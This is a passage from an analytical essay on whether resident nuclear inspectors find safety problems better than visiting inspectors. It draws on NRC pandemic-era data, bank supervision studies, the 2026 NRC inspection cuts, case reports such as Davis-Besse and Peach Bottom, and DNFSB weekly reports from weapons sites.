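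A resident is also on site when a pump fails and can begin a follow-up the same week, so a serious fault that becomes apparent will usually be on the record before the team arrives. That is a real advantage, but it is weak evidence of how well residents find faults that are still hidden. In addition, the teams' main task was to judge whether the company's system for finding problems worked. A team that got a company to repair a weak system could have prevented white findings without recording one.

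### When inspectors stayed at home

In March 2020 the NRC told its staff to work from home unless their task was critical. Guidance issued in the following weeks called for a resident to visit each site about once every three business days, and the agency postponed on-site baseline inspections by regional and headquarters staff. From late May the regions sent more people back. In November 2021 the NRC told inspectors to return to normal.

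A fault that lasts ten calendar days spans about seven working days. If a resident has a 5 per cent chance of noticing it on each day at the plant, coming every working day would give a 30 per cent chance of catching it (1 − 0.95⁷). Coming one working day in three, or about 2.3 days in total, would cut that chance to about 11 per cent. Green findings did reach their lowest point in 2020. King attributed the low to the pandemic's effect on inspections and the later rise to the recovery from it.

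Residents worked remotely on the other days. According to the NRC's *Initial Report on Challenges, Lessons Learned and Best Practices* (2021), residents at all 59 sites could access the company's computer systems from off site, although 28 per cent relied on personal devices to do so. They could follow plant data, read corrective action entries and review documents. Some arranged daily calls with the plant manager and senior operators. Several said they finished paperwork faster at home and could then spend their on-site days out in the plant.

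The total amount of inspection stayed high in 2020. The NRC counted nearly 150,000 hours of direct baseline inspection, or about 2,700 at a site with two reactors. That is well above the planning figure of 2,012, though the two may not count quite the same work. Inspectors completed more than the minimum number of samples and 89 per cent of their usual target. Findings reached their low that year despite the many hours of inspection. This suggests that inspectors find less in an hour at a screen than in an hour in the plant, as one would expect if much of a resident's value comes from seeing things that nobody has written down.

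However, findings might have been low in 2020 anyway, because they had already been falling for five years as inspectors applied a higher threshold, and the revised examples came into use only in 2019. The later rise is also inconclusive, since inspectors were back at the plants by the end of 2021 but King describes an increase that lasted until 2024. He also notes that the effect of the one-off training in 2015 fades as new inspectors replace those who attended, which could raise findings even if inspectors' presence did not change.

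The NRC's inspector general noted that companies had also reorganised work at the plants to protect staff. If they postponed some maintenance, crews had fewer chances to make mistakes, and inspectors had less to find. A shortage of inspectors should mainly reduce NRC-identified findings, while less maintenance should reduce self-revealed findings too. NRC-identified findings did vary more over these years, which fits a shortage of inspectors. But the change in threshold would produce the same pattern, because inspectors have little discretion over a pump that has visibly failed.

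During the pandemic, resident inspectors came less often at the same time as regional visits nearly stopped. Even if absence was the cause, we therefore cannot tell whether the absence of residents or of visitors mattered more.

Inspectors did not think that remote work could replace residents. The NRC surveyed its inspection staff and received 248 replies, a response rate of about 40 per cent. Its report describes apparently universal agreement that a resident could never do the whole job remotely, because some procedures require the inspector to be there and plant workers need somewhere private to raise concerns. Yet 98 per cent of residents thought that they could work from home for at least eight hours a week without becoming less effective, though they had an obvious interest in saying so. Their most common answer was 16 hours. Regional staff were less enthusiastic about routine remote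 inspection, and nearly half named no activity that they wanted to see done remotely more often.

The NRC's *Final Report for the Follow-On Review of the Lessons Learned* (2022) concluded that being on site was still the most effective method for most inspections. Regional teams that worked partly from home often ran past their planned end dates while they waited for documents and answers. They sometimes relied on photographs and videos made by the company, or asked a resident to look at equipment for them. An inspector in the room can check things that the company's footage leaves out. One foreign regulator told the NRC that its remote inspections had worked largely because its inspectors already knew the staff and the plants. Results from 2020 may therefore overstate how well remote oversight works, because residents were drawing on knowledge they had gained in person.

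The NRC made little effort to measure the effects of the absence. Its inspector general recommended that the agency consider how the changes might have affected inspection results, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Receives Passing Grade from OIG on COVID-19 Adaptations to Inspections* (2021). A working group then suggested that residents prioritize looking for trends that the pandemic had caused. In the NRC's *Plan and Timeline for Implementing Recommendations from the Follow-On Review*, the staff rejected this as an ineffective use of inspectors' time. In a presentation on the recovery, NRC staff said that some on-site functions had no suitable remote substitute, but that they planned no additional pandemic-related inspections.

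A better study still seems possible. Regional managers set the number of visits partly according to local infection rates, which have no obvious connection with the condition of a plant's equipment. A researcher could compare plants whose residents returned early with those whose residents returned late, and check whether the second group had more self-revealed findings in the following years. The comparison would have to adjust for the risk at each plant, which managers also considered when setting visits.

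### Evidence from bank examinations

Banks provide cleaner natural experiments, because the frequency of their examinations has sometimes changed for reasons unrelated to how well they were run. US rules allow small, healthy banks 18 months between full examinations, while banks above a certain size must have one every year. Banks just above that size are much like those just below it. Marcelo Rezende and Jason Wu compared the two groups in *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2014) and found that more frequent examinations raised profits by reducing losses on bad loans.

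In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche studied a larger disruption. In 1983 a regional supervisor of savings and loan associations, which mainly lent money for housing, moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of its supervisory staff stayed behind, and examinations became less frequent. The associations it oversaw then took more risks than similar ones elsewhere, and their failures were more costly.

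These results are good evidence that outside scrutiny changes behaviour, which the reactor data cannot show, but they are weaker evidence about resident inspectors. The banks in Rezende and Wu's study all had periodic examinations, so that result supports shorter gaps between audits. In the Dallas case, the supervisor lost experienced staff and local knowledge at the same time as it cut examinations, and any of these changes could have mattered. Banks also record more of their activity than reactors do, so a visiting engineer cannot reconstruct a careless shift months later the way a visiting examiner can reconstruct a bad loan.

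### The 2026 cuts

The NRC recently had to decide which kind of inspection to give up. The ADVANCE Act of 2024, a law meant to speed up the use of nuclear power, required it to find ways to improve its inspections, and an executive order President Trump signed in May 2025 directed it to reduce unnecessary burdens. In July 2025 the staff told inspectors to aim for the minimum number of samples in each procedure instead of the usual number. King sent the commissioners the larger package in February 2026, with these yearly totals for each site.

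| Area of inspection | Hours before | Hours proposed | Hours cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 | 348 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 | 81 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | 44 |
| Security | 287 | 149 | 138 |
| Corrective action, performance indicators and events | 327 | 165 | 162 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 | 773 |

King put the net reduction in residents' baseline work at 232 hours, so most of the cut is in visiting inspectors' hours. Residents are to spend 100 to 140 of the 232 hours helping with inspections that regional staff used to do alone, and keep the rest for unexpected work. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, the agency will also inspect remotely where documents and interviews are enough.

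The staff never tested the case for residents, so this should not be read as a verdict in favour of them. They assumed from the start that every operating plant would keep at least two residents, and looked for savings elsewhere. They based the assumption on the value of daily observation, a quick response to events and early detection of problems. Those reasons are sensible, but they are much the same as the ones the NRC gave in the 1970s.

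The case for the cuts was that plants had become safer, that several kinds of inspection found little, and that inspections took up the companies' time and money. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told staff that programmes such as radiation protection were mature and produced few findings because the companies had taken control of them. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, said in the agency's announcement that the changes "right-size our oversight program" (NRC (2026)).

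The staff also listed the drawbacks. Without large teams that study a plant's design in depth, inspectors may miss some latent faults, as the theory of detection would also predict. With less inspection, early signs of decline could be discovered later, and regions with more freedom to choose samples might become less consistent again.

The commissioners approved the package on 25 March 2026 with two notable changes. They kept a smaller version of the team that reviews corrective action, because they thought a company's ability to find and correct its own problems affected every other area. They also cut engineering inspections more than the staff had proposed. These inspections had averaged 280 hours a year, and the staff wanted to replace them with a yearly inspection of 175 hours. Morgan Lewis reports that the commissioners changed this to once every three years at Nieh's urging, reasoning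 that inspectors could sample engineering work under other procedures. If each inspection still takes 175 hours, that averages about 58 hours a year, roughly a fifth of the old figure.

Critics worried mainly about the reasons for the change. In *Trump has undermined the agency*, a CNN report from before the vote, Nilsen quoted the former NRC chair Allison Macfarlane, who pointed to Fukushima, where Japanese regulators had in effect let the plant's owner inspect itself. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists said the president's orders had "essentially broken the independence of the NRC". An unnamed NRC employee told Nilsen that inspectors had made significant safety findings that the plants had missed. The employee did not expect another major accident, but thought inspectors would overlook more and more staff would leave. Stephen Burns, a former commissioner, did not oppose a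 reduction in itself, but said the agency had to check afterwards whether the decision was right.

The inspection cuts are also part of a wider shift, which Camacho (2026) described in *NRC weighs slashing inspections as part of a wider agency shake-up*. The NRC plans to centralise oversight and create an office for licensing new kinds of reactor. The commissioners told the staff to prepare regional inspectors for licensing work. They also let companies write more of the scenario for the mock attacks that test a plant's guards. After the current three-year cycle, the NRC will watch an exercise that the company runs. Changes to the oversight process will no longer need a vote unless a majority of commissioners asks for one. The NRC has not yet decided whether the next generation of reactors will have resident inspectors.

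It is too early to know what the cuts have done. The staff plan to finish their review by December 2028, and the review of engineering inspections is due two years after the new procedure begins. Green findings will be of little use in either review, because the commissioners also raised the threshold for recording them. Under the new test, a problem generally must have had an actual effect, such as making a safety system inoperable. A fault that only reduces a safety margin will usually count as minor, even though finding such faults before they cause trouble is a large part of an inspector's job. The official who signed for the Midwestern region did not concur with King's paper.

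The reviewers will have to rely on rarer events. GAO counted 257 escalated findings nationwide in 13 years, or about 20 a year. If these have since fallen by 70 per cent, as findings above green have, there are now about six a year. Two years of data would then contain about a dozen, too few for anyone to distinguish a 50 per cent rise in serious problems from chance.

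## Case reports from nuclear power plants

When serious problems are too rare for statistics, investigators can study individual cases to learn who was on site, what those people could have seen, what they did about it and who eventually found the problem. The fullest answers come from the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where resident inspectors worked for years while the reactor vessel slowly corroded.

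### Three Mile Island, 1979

The NRC's resident inspector programme was still new when the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began on 28 March 1979, and the plant appears to have had no resident inspector. Plant staff phoned the NRC's regional office soon after seven that morning, three hours into the accident, and reached an answering service. The first inspectors arrived from the regional office at about ten.

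A resident inspector living nearby could have reached the control room hours earlier and given the agency a first-hand account. But much of the core was already ruined by seven o'clock, so an inspector called out of bed would probably have arrived too late to save it.

An inspector might have been more useful in the days before the Three Mile Island accident than during it. Two valves on the backup water supply to the steam generators had been wrongly shut, probably since a test two days earlier, and the operators did not notice until eight minutes into the accident. Resident inspectors check for this kind of fault, whereas an annual two-week audit would have had only about a 4 per cent chance of overlapping with it. However, the shut valves contributed little to the core damage. The main causes were a relief valve that stuck open and operators who misread their instruments and cut back the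 emergency cooling.

*Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004), a history sponsored by the NRC, blamed the crisis on mistakes, oversights and misjudgments. Many of these concerned training and design, which a resident inspector at one plant could have done little about. The accident is therefore a better argument for having an inspector close by in an emergency than for the claim that a resident would have prevented it.

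### Davis-Besse, 2002

The cooling water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. At Davis-Besse the water leaked through a crack in a nozzle, one of the tubes that carry the control rods through the reactor vessel's steel lid, or head. The acid ate through more than six inches of steel. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, an internal review from 2002, only a thin stainless steel lining that was not designed to hold back the water was still doing so.

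GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called the corrosion of the reactor vessel head at Davis-Besse the most serious safety issue at an American commercial reactor since Three Mile Island. NRC inspectors concluded that the corrosion had gone on for at least four years. The NRC preliminarily estimated that the plant could have run another 2 to 13 months before the head failed.

Workers found the cavity partly by luck on 5 March 2002, when a cracked nozzle they were repairing tipped to one side. It could not have tipped if the steel around it had been sound. They were examining the nozzles because NRC headquarters had asked the owners of similar reactors to do so after serious cracks were found in 2001 at the Oconee plant in South Carolina. The discovery therefore came from comparing plants, which GAO had described in 1979 as the strength of the regional system.

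### What the residents could see

The first signs appeared in the containment, the sealed building around the reactor, where boric acid in the air clogged the coolers and the filters of the radiation monitors.

| Sign | Before the trouble | From 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained coolant leakage, in gallons a minute | About 0.06 or less | Up to 0.8, then 0.15 to 0.25 after a repair in 1999 |
| Cleaning of the air coolers | Seldom | 28 times by May 2001 |
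| Changes of the radiation monitors' filters | Monthly | Anything from daily to every two weeks |

The leakage never exceeded the NRC's limit of one gallon a minute. A known fault in the piping of a relief valve explained most of the rise in 1998, and the company, FirstEnergy, corrected the fault in May 1999. Leakage then settled at roughly three or four times its old level. FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle beside the cavity had leaked only 0.025 gallons a minute, which is too little to detect in a total that varied from day to day.

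Rust was a better clue than boric acid alone, which could have come from any leaking joint, because rust meant that something made of steel was corroding. From May 1999 the filters collected a reddish-brown material, which a laboratory identified as iron oxide, probably from a very small steam leak. The task force thought the rust should have changed how the NRC saw the leak.

During a refuelling shutdown in April 2000, the company's staff filed a report, with photographs, of red-brown deposits that had run out from the head. The deposits were up to an inch and a half thick and totalled about 15 gallons. A company official told investigators that he had shown the report to one of the two resident inspectors. This inspector told GAO that he did not remember it and would not have thought the condition significant anyway. The other inspector did not remember the photographs either, but thought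 he might well have read the report.

The senior resident told the task force that he had known about deposits on the head, which he recalled as white crystals. He neither followed them up nor mentioned them to his supervisor. He trusted the company to deal with them because he had thought well of its boric acid corrosion programme when he reviewed it the year before, after acid damaged three of the eight nuts on another valve. This looks more like ordinary confidence in an earlier judgement than favouritism. A newcomer would have had no such judgement to rely on, which is a reason to rotate inspectors even if none is ever co-opted.

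### Why the signs led nowhere

None of the inspectors the task force interviewed had training in boric acid corrosion or in the cracking of this type of nozzle. In the detection formula, their daily chance of recognising the problem was close to zero, so more days on site did little to raise the overall chance of detection. Regional officials told GAO that the vessel head was "not on the radar screen".

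Davis-Besse also had one resident inspector instead of two from November 1998 to October 1999, when the symptoms were at their worst. The NRC spent 1,422 inspection hours there in 1999, compared with an average of 2,558 at the region's single-reactor sites. The agency regarded the plant as a "good performer" and sent its staff to plants in more obvious trouble. GAO doubted that full staffing would have been enough, since inspectors had time to follow up only a few of the several hundred problem reports that a plant produces each month.

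The residents did write about the leak or its symptoms in five consecutive inspection reports, covering February to September 1999. In the last, they noted that nobody knew where the rust was coming from and that the company planned a thorough search at the next shutdown. No inspector then checked whether the company had carried out the search properly. When regional staff summarised the five reports for the agency's yearly assessment, they included only two entries, both praising the company.

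From April 2000, the current oversight process kept minor matters out of inspection reports, so the leak no longer appeared in them because it was below the limit. One resident inspector thought that clogged filters were now outside the scope of inspection, though the task force disagreed. The higher threshold of 2026 could also keep other early signs of trouble out of the reports, since rust in a filter, for example, does not make a safety system inoperable.

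Accounts differ on how widely the adverse conditions were known within the regional office. The NRC's inspector general, Bell (2004), says in the memo *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* that a resident reported them to his regional manager, but that the information did not reach other managers. The branch chief responsible for the plant told the task force that he usually raised such matters at the region's daily meeting. His logbook contained many references to the symptoms over about three years. Most of the senior managers did not recall hearing about them.

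### What visiting inspectors missed

Visiting specialists had several chances to find this defect and missed it each time, although in theory they should have had the advantage with a defect of this kind.

A regional inspector watched tests of a weld on the vessel head in April 2000, the same week the company filmed heavy deposits on the head. He also reviewed a report that boric acid was blocking the view of the head's bolts, and judged the company's response appropriate. He later remembered nothing unusual. Another inspector had watched similar tests in 1998, at about the time the company was cleaning the head. Radiation protection inspectors reviewed the cleaning of the air coolers in 1999 and 2001. They assessed workers' radiation exposure but did not ask why the coolers kept clogging.

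The best chance to catch the leak came in February 2001, when a team visited to review the corrective action system, about two and a half years after the previous review. The team read one-line summaries of the company's problem reports. One mentioned boric acid leaking from the openings around the head, but the team did not select that report for a closer look. The full report included the amount of acid and its red-brown color. Residents and regional managers could have pointed the team to the leak but did not.

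The company's own auditors did no better. They praised the cleaning of the reactor head in 2000 without looking at the head or the videotapes, although much of the boric acid was still there.

A different periodic inspection might have succeeded. In 1991 the NRC issued a procedure for inspecting plants' programmes against boric acid corrosion. Its staff had first planned to use the procedure at every second refuelling, but the agency made it optional, and inspectors used it at only 15 reactors in ten years. The NRC cancelled it in September 2001, less than six months before workers found the cavity. France required extensive testing of the nozzles at every refuelling, with the insulation removed. Such tests would probably have revealed the cracks at Davis-Besse. The visiting inspectors there had not been told to examine the nozzles and lacked the instruments to do so.

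### Failing to see and failing to act

NRC headquarters made a separate error in the autumn of 2001. It had asked plants at high risk of nozzle cracking to inspect by 31 December, but FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the end of March to inspect Davis-Besse. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down. They had judged in September that it met only one of five safety principles, and later doubted that it met even that one.

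At the end of November the company offered a compromise. It would shut the reactor down by 16 February and, until then, run it seven degrees Fahrenheit cooler and keep a designated operator ready to start emergency cooling. The NRC accepted within days and dropped the order. One NRC official described the company's measures as "window dressing". The agency later learned that the operator would have other duties.

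GAO found that the NRC believed it needed firm proof of a leak before it could order a shutdown, although only a shutdown could provide that proof. It also found that the agency's risk estimate was flawed, and that even this estimate exceeded the risk the NRC normally accepted. Because the agency had kept so few records of its reasoning, GAO could not tell whether the decision was reasonable.

The NRC staff's motive was also in dispute. According to ENR, a construction industry magazine, the inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the staff had allowed the delay largely because they worried about the cost to the company. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, sharply criticised that conclusion. In a formal reply, NRC (2003) argued that its request had let owners justify a later date, and that the inspector general had not challenged the staff's technical assessment. NRC (2004) also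 complained that a draft of GAO's report lacked balance.

The delay past the December deadline lasted 47 days, while the corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years. Judged by duration, the failure to detect the corrosion was much larger than the delay, although the delay came when the head was weakest.

The two failures were also connected. *Response to Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry Case No. 03-02S* (Collins, 2004) lists the inspector general's finding that inspectors at the plant never passed on the 2000 report about the deposits, so headquarters decided without it. The staff were considering whether a cracked nozzle might break off and did not know that the steel around it was corroding away. FirstEnergy showed them still pictures of nozzles free of heavy deposits, not the videotape of the acid, though one of its managers said he had told them that some acid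 remained. The residents were the agency's best independent check on the company's account, and such a check may be the most useful thing a resident can offer a distant headquarters.

Information also failed to get from headquarters to inspectors. Headquarters had written to plant owners about boric acid in 1988 and about nozzle cracking in 1997, but had not added either subject to its inspections. Bell argued that inspectors who knew about this work would have recognised the importance of the 2000 report. He also thought the agency's remedies focused too narrowly on boric acid and did too little about communication.

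Those remedies included training on corrosion and a review of trends by resident inspectors every six months. The NRC also began to require in-depth reviews of three to six of a plant's problems each year, in addition to the team visits. These yearly reviews are part of the work that King's staff later found more productive than the team visits.

### Peach Bottom, 1987 and 2007

The residents at Davis-Besse saw the signs of a problem but did not understand them, whereas the problem at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania would have been obvious to anyone who saw it. On 31 March 1987, about a week after receiving a tip, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because control room operators had been sleeping on duty. The sleeping had gone on for at least five months, particularly on the night shift, and some of the shift's supervisors were involved.

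The residents worked mainly by day, so they had little chance of seeing it. Volgenau had argued against round-the-clock presence without accounting for the possibility that operators behave differently when they don't expect an inspector.

An ordinary audit would have done no better than the residents, since auditors also work by day and operators stay awake when visitors are present. Unannounced night visits would have been cheap and effective. If operators slept on one night in five, a single visit on a random night would have had a 20 per cent chance of finding them asleep, and ten such visits an 89 per cent chance of doing so at least once, provided that nobody at the gate warned the control room.

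In 2007, security guards at a nuclear plant owned by Exelon slept in the room where they waited between patrols. A former security manager wrote to the NRC about it in March. The NRC passed his complaint to Exelon, which said it could not confirm it. In September, a New York television station told the NRC that it had a video, filmed by one of the guards, of colleagues asleep. The NRC then sent its own team.

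The agency had known of the allegation for about six months, and its mistake was letting the company investigate itself. A resident inspector could have checked the room at odd hours, but guards who saw the inspector coming could have woken each other.

Insiders exposed the problem both times. Employees are present on every shift and far outnumber any inspectorate. Giving them a private office where they can talk to a resident inspector may uncover more misconduct than the inspector's own tours, but only if the agency checks what they report.

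### Two successful catches

Fort Calhoun, a plant beside the Missouri River in Nebraska, is a well-known example of successful inspection. Its plan for a severe flood relied partly on workers stacking sandbags on top of steel floodgates. NRC inspectors doubted that this would work, and in October 2010 the agency issued a yellow finding over the owner's objections. The owner then strengthened the plant's flood defences. In June 2011 the river rose above ground level at the plant and stayed there for weeks, but the important buildings remained dry.

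The flood stopped several feet short of the level in the inspectors' worst case, so the old defences might also have held. The case also does not clearly favour residents. Crediting them would require evidence that a resident was the first to question the sandbags, and visiting engineers also typically check flood plans against a plant's design. The weakness was long-standing, so a competent audit could have found it in any year.

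A smaller catch at Davis-Besse is better evidence for resident inspectors. In December 1998 the company searched the containment for leaks and found one at a valve on the cooling system. It planned to repair the leak without removing the insulation. An inspector from the resident office asked about this plan because acid had recently corroded the nuts on another valve. The company then removed the insulation and found a second leak, which extended about three-quarters of the way around the joint between the valve's body and its cover. It repaired both leaks.

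An annual audit would almost certainly have missed this, because the question was useful only while the crew was planning the job. The inspector also knew of a recent case of acid damage under insulation. The same office had missed the corrosion of the vessel head, but it could catch a similar problem once it knew what to look for.

### Why case reports understate successful inspections

The inspection report on that valve praised the company for its efforts to minimise the leak, but its summary did not mention that the company had acted only after an inspector's question. The inspector's role became known because the task force reviewed old reports after a near-disaster at the same plant. Similar interventions at plants that never had a near-disaster would mostly remain unknown.

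Accidents are different, because investigators write about them at length. Suppose 100 serious faults arise. Whether residents catch 90 of them early or only ten, the case reports will describe some of the faults they missed. Nearly every report will be about residents who failed, so we cannot use a collection of such reports to estimate how often residents succeed.

The choice of cases also depends on how badly things turned out. In 2020 a pipe in the backup water system at Diablo Canyon in California leaked because it had corroded under its insulation. The NRC rated the related finding as having very low safety significance. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *The NRC's Oversight of the Auxiliary Feedwater System at Diablo Canyon* (2022) followed allegations that the agency had not inspected the system properly. Far fewer people have heard of that leak than of Davis-Besse, although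 both plants had resident inspectors and both cases involved corrosion that was hard to see.

Investigators also know where to look, so the report on the deposits at Davis-Besse stands out to them. At the time, it was one of thousands that the plant produced in a year. To judge the residents fairly, we would need to know how many equally worrying reports they followed up without finding a problem.

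Case reports are more useful for explaining how inspectors miss problems than for showing their successes. The resident inspectors at Davis-Besse lacked specialist knowledge, and those at Peach Bottom were absent at night. More hours on the day shift would not have helped with either problem. To get a fairer picture of its residents' successes, an agency could ask them to log each time one of their questions changed what the company did, and have someone else check a sample of the entries.

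## Case reports from nuclear weapons facilities

The closest thing to such a log is the short weekly report that resident inspectors write at the sites that build and maintain American nuclear weapons. The public could read these reports until mid-2026. The inspectors work for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB, or the Board), which has about 130 employees. The Board cannot give orders, so it has to rely on persuasion and publicity, as an outside evaluator inside a private company might.

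### A board that can recommend but not order

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988. The Department of Energy owns the weapons sites and hires contractors to run them. Until then it had also judged their nuclear safety itself, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not license most weapons facilities. Many of the plants were decades old and badly contaminated, and the 1986 Chernobyl disaster had drawn attention to the department's own reactors. Congress wanted independent experts to examine the sites, but it did not give an outside regulator the power to halt weapons production.

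The Board is supposed to have five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. When they see a serious problem, they can send a formal recommendation to the Secretary of Energy, who must respond in public. They can also hold hearings, investigate, and ask the department for reports by a set date. The Board cannot cite the department for violations, according to the trade press article *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* in Exchange Monitor. A Secretary who ignores the Board risks bad publicity and questions from Congress, but not the fines or reactor closures that the NRC can impose on companies that defy it.

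The Board's right of access looks as strong on paper as the NRC's. The law requires the Secretary to provide "prompt and unfettered access to facilities, personnel, and information" that the Board considers necessary, but there is no fine for a refusal.

The Board has resident inspectors at five sites: Hanford in Washington State, Los Alamos in New Mexico, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Pantex in Texas and Savannah River in South Carolina. It called them site representatives until it voted to change the name in October 2016, according to the *Documents* page on DNFSB's website. At other sites, such as the one in Nevada, an engineer based elsewhere visits from time to time and writes a monthly report.

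The residents at each weapons site oversee both the contractor and the local field office of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for weapons. The field office's staff also supervise the contractor every day.

NRC residents leave minor matters out of their inspection reports, which is how the leak at Davis-Besse was overlooked. The Board's weekly reports have no such threshold, so a resident can mention a blocked filter or a confusing label without first showing that it broke a rule, and readers can notice if the problem recurs.

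### What the weekly reports contain

The table lists nine problems from six weekly reports on Pantex, which assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons, and Los Alamos, which makes plutonium parts.

| Site and report (2026) | Problem | Who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Pantex, 24 April | Safety review relied on assumptions that nobody had secured | Resident inspectors |
| Pantex, 8 May | Technicians used an assembly procedure for disassembly | Contractor |
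| Pantex, 8 May | Maintenance of safety-critical vehicles without detailed instructions since 2022 | Contractor |
| Pantex, 22 May | Safety control missing from a procedure | Contractor's five-year review |
| Pantex, 29 May | Ill-fitting cover placed on high explosive | Technicians, in 2012 |
| Pantex, 29 May | Emergency plan relied on remote controls that most buildings lacked | Resident inspectors |
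| Los Alamos, 15 May | Work on a ventilation duct not reported to the operations centre | Operations staff, the next day |
| Los Alamos, 15 May | Workers wearing expired radiation badges | Contractor |
| Los Alamos, 29 May | Too much container volume in a glovebox | Workers in training |

Contractor employees found seven of the nine problems. This is unsurprising, since each site has thousands of employees and only a couple of resident inspectors. Six reports are also too few to give a reliable proportion. The residents often contributed after the initial discovery, by asking a question or remembering an earlier case.

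Pantex's resident inspectors themselves found a discrepancy in the contractor's safety review for removing some abandoned power poles. According to DNFSB's *Pantex Plant Resident Inspectors Activity Report for Week Ending April 24, 2026* (2026), the contractor assumed that one of three fire pumphouses would be out of service during the work and that the other two would keep the fire main supplied. The residents checked the operations logbook, which did not list that pumphouse as unavailable but did show that one of the other two was inoperable.

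The contractor showed that its equipment could not have fallen on the pumphouse, so harm was unlikely. The residents then asked how the plant made sure the assumptions in its safety reviews stayed true. They had seen the same weakness in 2025, when staff moved sensitive material past a barricade although a review had assumed the area would stay clear. The field office promised to look into the issue. A visiting team could have read the same logbook, but would have had to pick this job out of all the other work at the plant.

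Resident inspectors sometimes notice problems by accident. One was sitting in on an oral examination for a production manager in May 2026 when the fire alarm went off several times. Maintenance workers were testing it and had not properly warned the people in the building. DNFSB's *Pantex Plant Resident Inspectors Activity Report for Week Ending May 29, 2026* (2026) notes that the residents had already seen such tests done with little or no warning during work on high explosive and nuclear material. An auditor checking the alarms would probably find that they worked, but might well not learn that they startled people handling explosives.

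The most worrying of the six entries, in the same report, concerns a cover that technicians at Pantex placed over high explosive during certain operations. A protective part left too little room for the cover, so securing it pressed on the explosive in a way nobody had analysed. Technicians pointed this out in 2012 and engineers designed a new cover, but the plant never introduced it. Technicians recently raised the problem again, and the contractor stopped using the old cover only after its operations specialists asked why it would not sit properly.

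The people who handled the cover knew about the problem all along, but several formal safety reviews missed it, which is evidence against relying on periodic examinations. However, the Board also had inspectors at Pantex throughout those years, and there is no indication that they caught it.

Periodic reviews also catch problems. DNFSB's *Pantex Plant Resident Inspectors Activity Report for Week Ending May 22, 2026* (2026) describes a review that the contractor's staff carry out every five years, in which they compared the required safety controls with a procedure for work on nuclear explosives. They found that part of the procedure lacked a control meant to stop equipment from striking something it shouldn't. A resident watching technicians carefully follow the procedure might have had no reason to suspect that a step was missing.

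### Repeated faults, night shifts and thin staffing

One of the main advantages of resident inspectors is that they remember earlier incidents at the site. In May 2026 workers at Los Alamos's plutonium facility blocked off a ventilation duct without telling the operations centre, which therefore did not apply the restrictions required when work affects the barrier that keeps plutonium inside the building. Operations staff noticed the next day. The residents connected the incident to a hole that a construction crew had drilled through the facility's wall the year before, and to a similar omission in 2021, according to DNFSB's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Resident Inspectors Activity Report* (2026) for the week ending 15 May. Together, the three cases suggest that the site's planning process does not reliably identify work that affects safety systems, whereas the 2026 case alone looks like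 a lapse in communication that the site caught quickly.

The residents did the same after a night shift in April, when a bag of radioactive waste broke open in a corridor and left a trail of brown, sticky material. After a similar spill in 2025, the contractor had required triple bags or thicker ones for sharp waste. The waste that spilled in April was in three bags, so this precaution was evidently not enough. The residents' account is in DNFSB's Los Alamos report for 24 April, two weeks after the spill. They could tell that the precaution had failed without being present at the spill, but they had to know that the precaution existed.

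Defense Daily, citing an earlier inspectors' report, reported that the plutonium facility at Los Alamos was moving to operations around the clock, seven days a week. With only two resident inspectors, the building will have no inspector in it for most of those hours, as is the case at a power reactor.

Residents can also see when other overseers are short-staffed. According to DNFSB's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Resident Inspectors Activity Report* (2026) for 29 May, the NNSA's field office at Los Alamos had about 75 per cent of its planned staff and expected to lose several more people within months, many of them involved in overseeing the contractor's safety. The planned number was out of date because it did not account for the site's faster pace of work. The residents raised their concerns with the field office and their own managers.

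A visiting team could have learned the 75 per cent figure by asking one question. But resident inspectors can more easily follow the trends that determine its significance, such as who is about to leave and how much more work is coming. According to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB inspectors raise concerns over NNSA staffing at Los Alamos* (2026), the residents did not name any oversight task that the office had dropped, so they were warning of a risk rather than reporting a failure. *GAO Finds Workforce Slump In Nuclear Weapons Agency* (Setty, 2026) reports that GAO found in October that the number of employees in critical jobs across the NNSA was still falling during the agency's heaviest workload since the Cold War.

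The residents' presence also has gaps. In the week ending 1 May 2026, apparently no resident was at work at any of the five sites. Those at Los Alamos, Pantex, Savannah River and Hanford were in Washington, mostly to brief the Board, and wrote only a line or two in their weekly reports to say so. Those at Oak Ridge were out of the office. The Board could easily stagger such trips so that a contractor never has a week when it knows nobody is watching.

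### From a concern to a change on site

Residents can sometimes get a problem fixed within days by raising it with the contractor. Pantex's emergency plan required staff to shut down buildings' ventilation by remote control if hazardous material escaped nearby. An engineer told the residents that the ventilation in most buildings could not be shut down that way, and nobody kept a list of the buildings where it could. When the residents pointed out the mismatch, the contractor began making sure that building wardens had what they needed to seal the ducts by hand, without the Board having to write a letter.

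Larger problems take longer to fix, as criticality safety at Los Alamos shows. A criticality accident is an uncontrolled chain reaction that can start when too much plutonium or uranium is too close together, and the burst of radiation can kill people nearby. In August 2011, technicians at the plutonium facility lined up eight plutonium rods for a photograph, closer together than the rules allowed. No chain reaction followed, but the Board's inspectors reported the incident and kept reporting weaknesses in the facility's criticality controls.

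Specialists from the Board's headquarters reviewed those controls in 2013. On 27 June that year, the laboratory's director paused most work in the facility, and that summer the Board sent its staff's findings to the NNSA in a letter. Some operations did not restart for more than three years. The residents should not get sole credit for the pause, because the Board could not have ordered it and the NNSA and the laboratory's own reviewers were also worried. The residents kept bringing the subject to the attention of people who could act on it, and specialists then provided the detailed case.

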